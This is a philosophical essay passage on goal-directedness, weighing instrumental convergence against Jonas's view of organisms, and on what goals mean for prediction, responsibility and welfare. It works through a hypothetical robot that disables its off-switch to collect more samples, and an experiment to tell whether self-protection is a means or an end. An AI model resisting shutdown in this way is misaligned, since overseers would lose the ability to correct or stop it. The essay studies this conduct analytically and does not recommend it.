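A machine with nothing at stake may still resist when people try to switch it off. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued, roughly, that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, because it could not achieve the goal if it stopped working. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since very different goals lead to the same means. The machine would protect itself in order to achieve some other goal, whereas for Jonas an organism's other goals serve its survival.

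Suppose a robot collects one rock sample an hour for 10 hours, and there is a one in five chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. On average, it will collect 8 samples. If it can spend the first hour disabling the switch, it will collect 9. A robot that chose whatever led to the most samples would disable the switch, even though being switched off is no worse for it than being left on. The argument requires a machine that can work out what the switch does and interfere with it, which a thermostat can't do.

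The test for means and ends in *Discovering Agents* could show which is the means and which is the end. The engineers could give the robot the goal of having samples collected, no matter who collects them, and tell it that a replacement will take over at once if it is switched off. Leaving the switch alone now leads to 10 samples. If the robot leaves it alone, it was protecting itself only for the sake of the samples. If it still disables the switch, either it doesn't believe the engineers or it has come to treat staying on as a goal in its own right.

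Without such an experiment, a system's final goal is hard to tell apart from an intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system can affect its final goal only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the goal. If the robot must be running to collect samples, and nothing else it does affects how many it collects, then watching it gives as much evidence that it wants to keep running as that it wants samples.

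Organisms don't always fit Jonas's order either. A selectionist could point to the *E. coli* cell that bursts to release colicin and argue that survival was only a means to reproduction. Conversely, an accident of training could lead a machine to protect itself as an end. On Jonas's view, that alone would not put anything at stake for the machine, because it still would not be rebuilding itself.

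### Prediction, responsibility and welfare

People ascribe goals to machines for at least three purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

An engineer who wants to predict whether the robot will disable its switch can use the view that goals are patterns in behaviour, without deciding whether the robot is an agent in Barandiaran's sense. But she needs to know whether the goal she attributes to it will still predict its behaviour in new conditions, and the other views can help with that. Evidence about what the robot represents may reveal what it will do when the map is wrong. Its training history may explain why it goes after a useless key, much as past selection explains why some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets.

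Responsibility requires more than having a goal. A dog that digs up a flower bed has a goal, and probably represents the bone it is looking for, but we don't hold it responsible as we would a person. We expect a responsible person to understand the objections to what she is doing and to be able to stop because of them. This is close to the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that Fulda expects of a thinker and says bacteria lack. A language model can discuss objections at length, but it is harder to tell whether they affect what it does for the right reasons, and a high score for goal-directedness doesn't show that they do.

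The history of a goal also affects who should answer for its results. If much of a machine's direction comes from the process that created it, as Kenton and colleagues hold, it makes sense to consider holding responsible the people who ran that process, even when they did not intend the result. A fine gives a company a reason to behave because its owners lose money, but no penalty can make things worse for a machine to which nothing matters. Retraining the machine or switching it off may be a sensible precaution, but it would not be a punishment.

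The two views most relevant to welfare are the organisational account and the view that mattering requires feeling. Neither treats success in pursuing a goal as enough for something to matter to a system, so the chess program could become much better at winning, and much harder to stop, without giving anyone a new reason to think that losing is bad for it.

A low score for goal-directedness is not evidence that a system lacks welfare either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A kitten that cannot affect whether its mother warms it would score zero for being warm, even though warmth would be good for it. A machine that rebuilt its own parts, or one that could suffer, might likewise have something at stake even if it did badly on every test described here.
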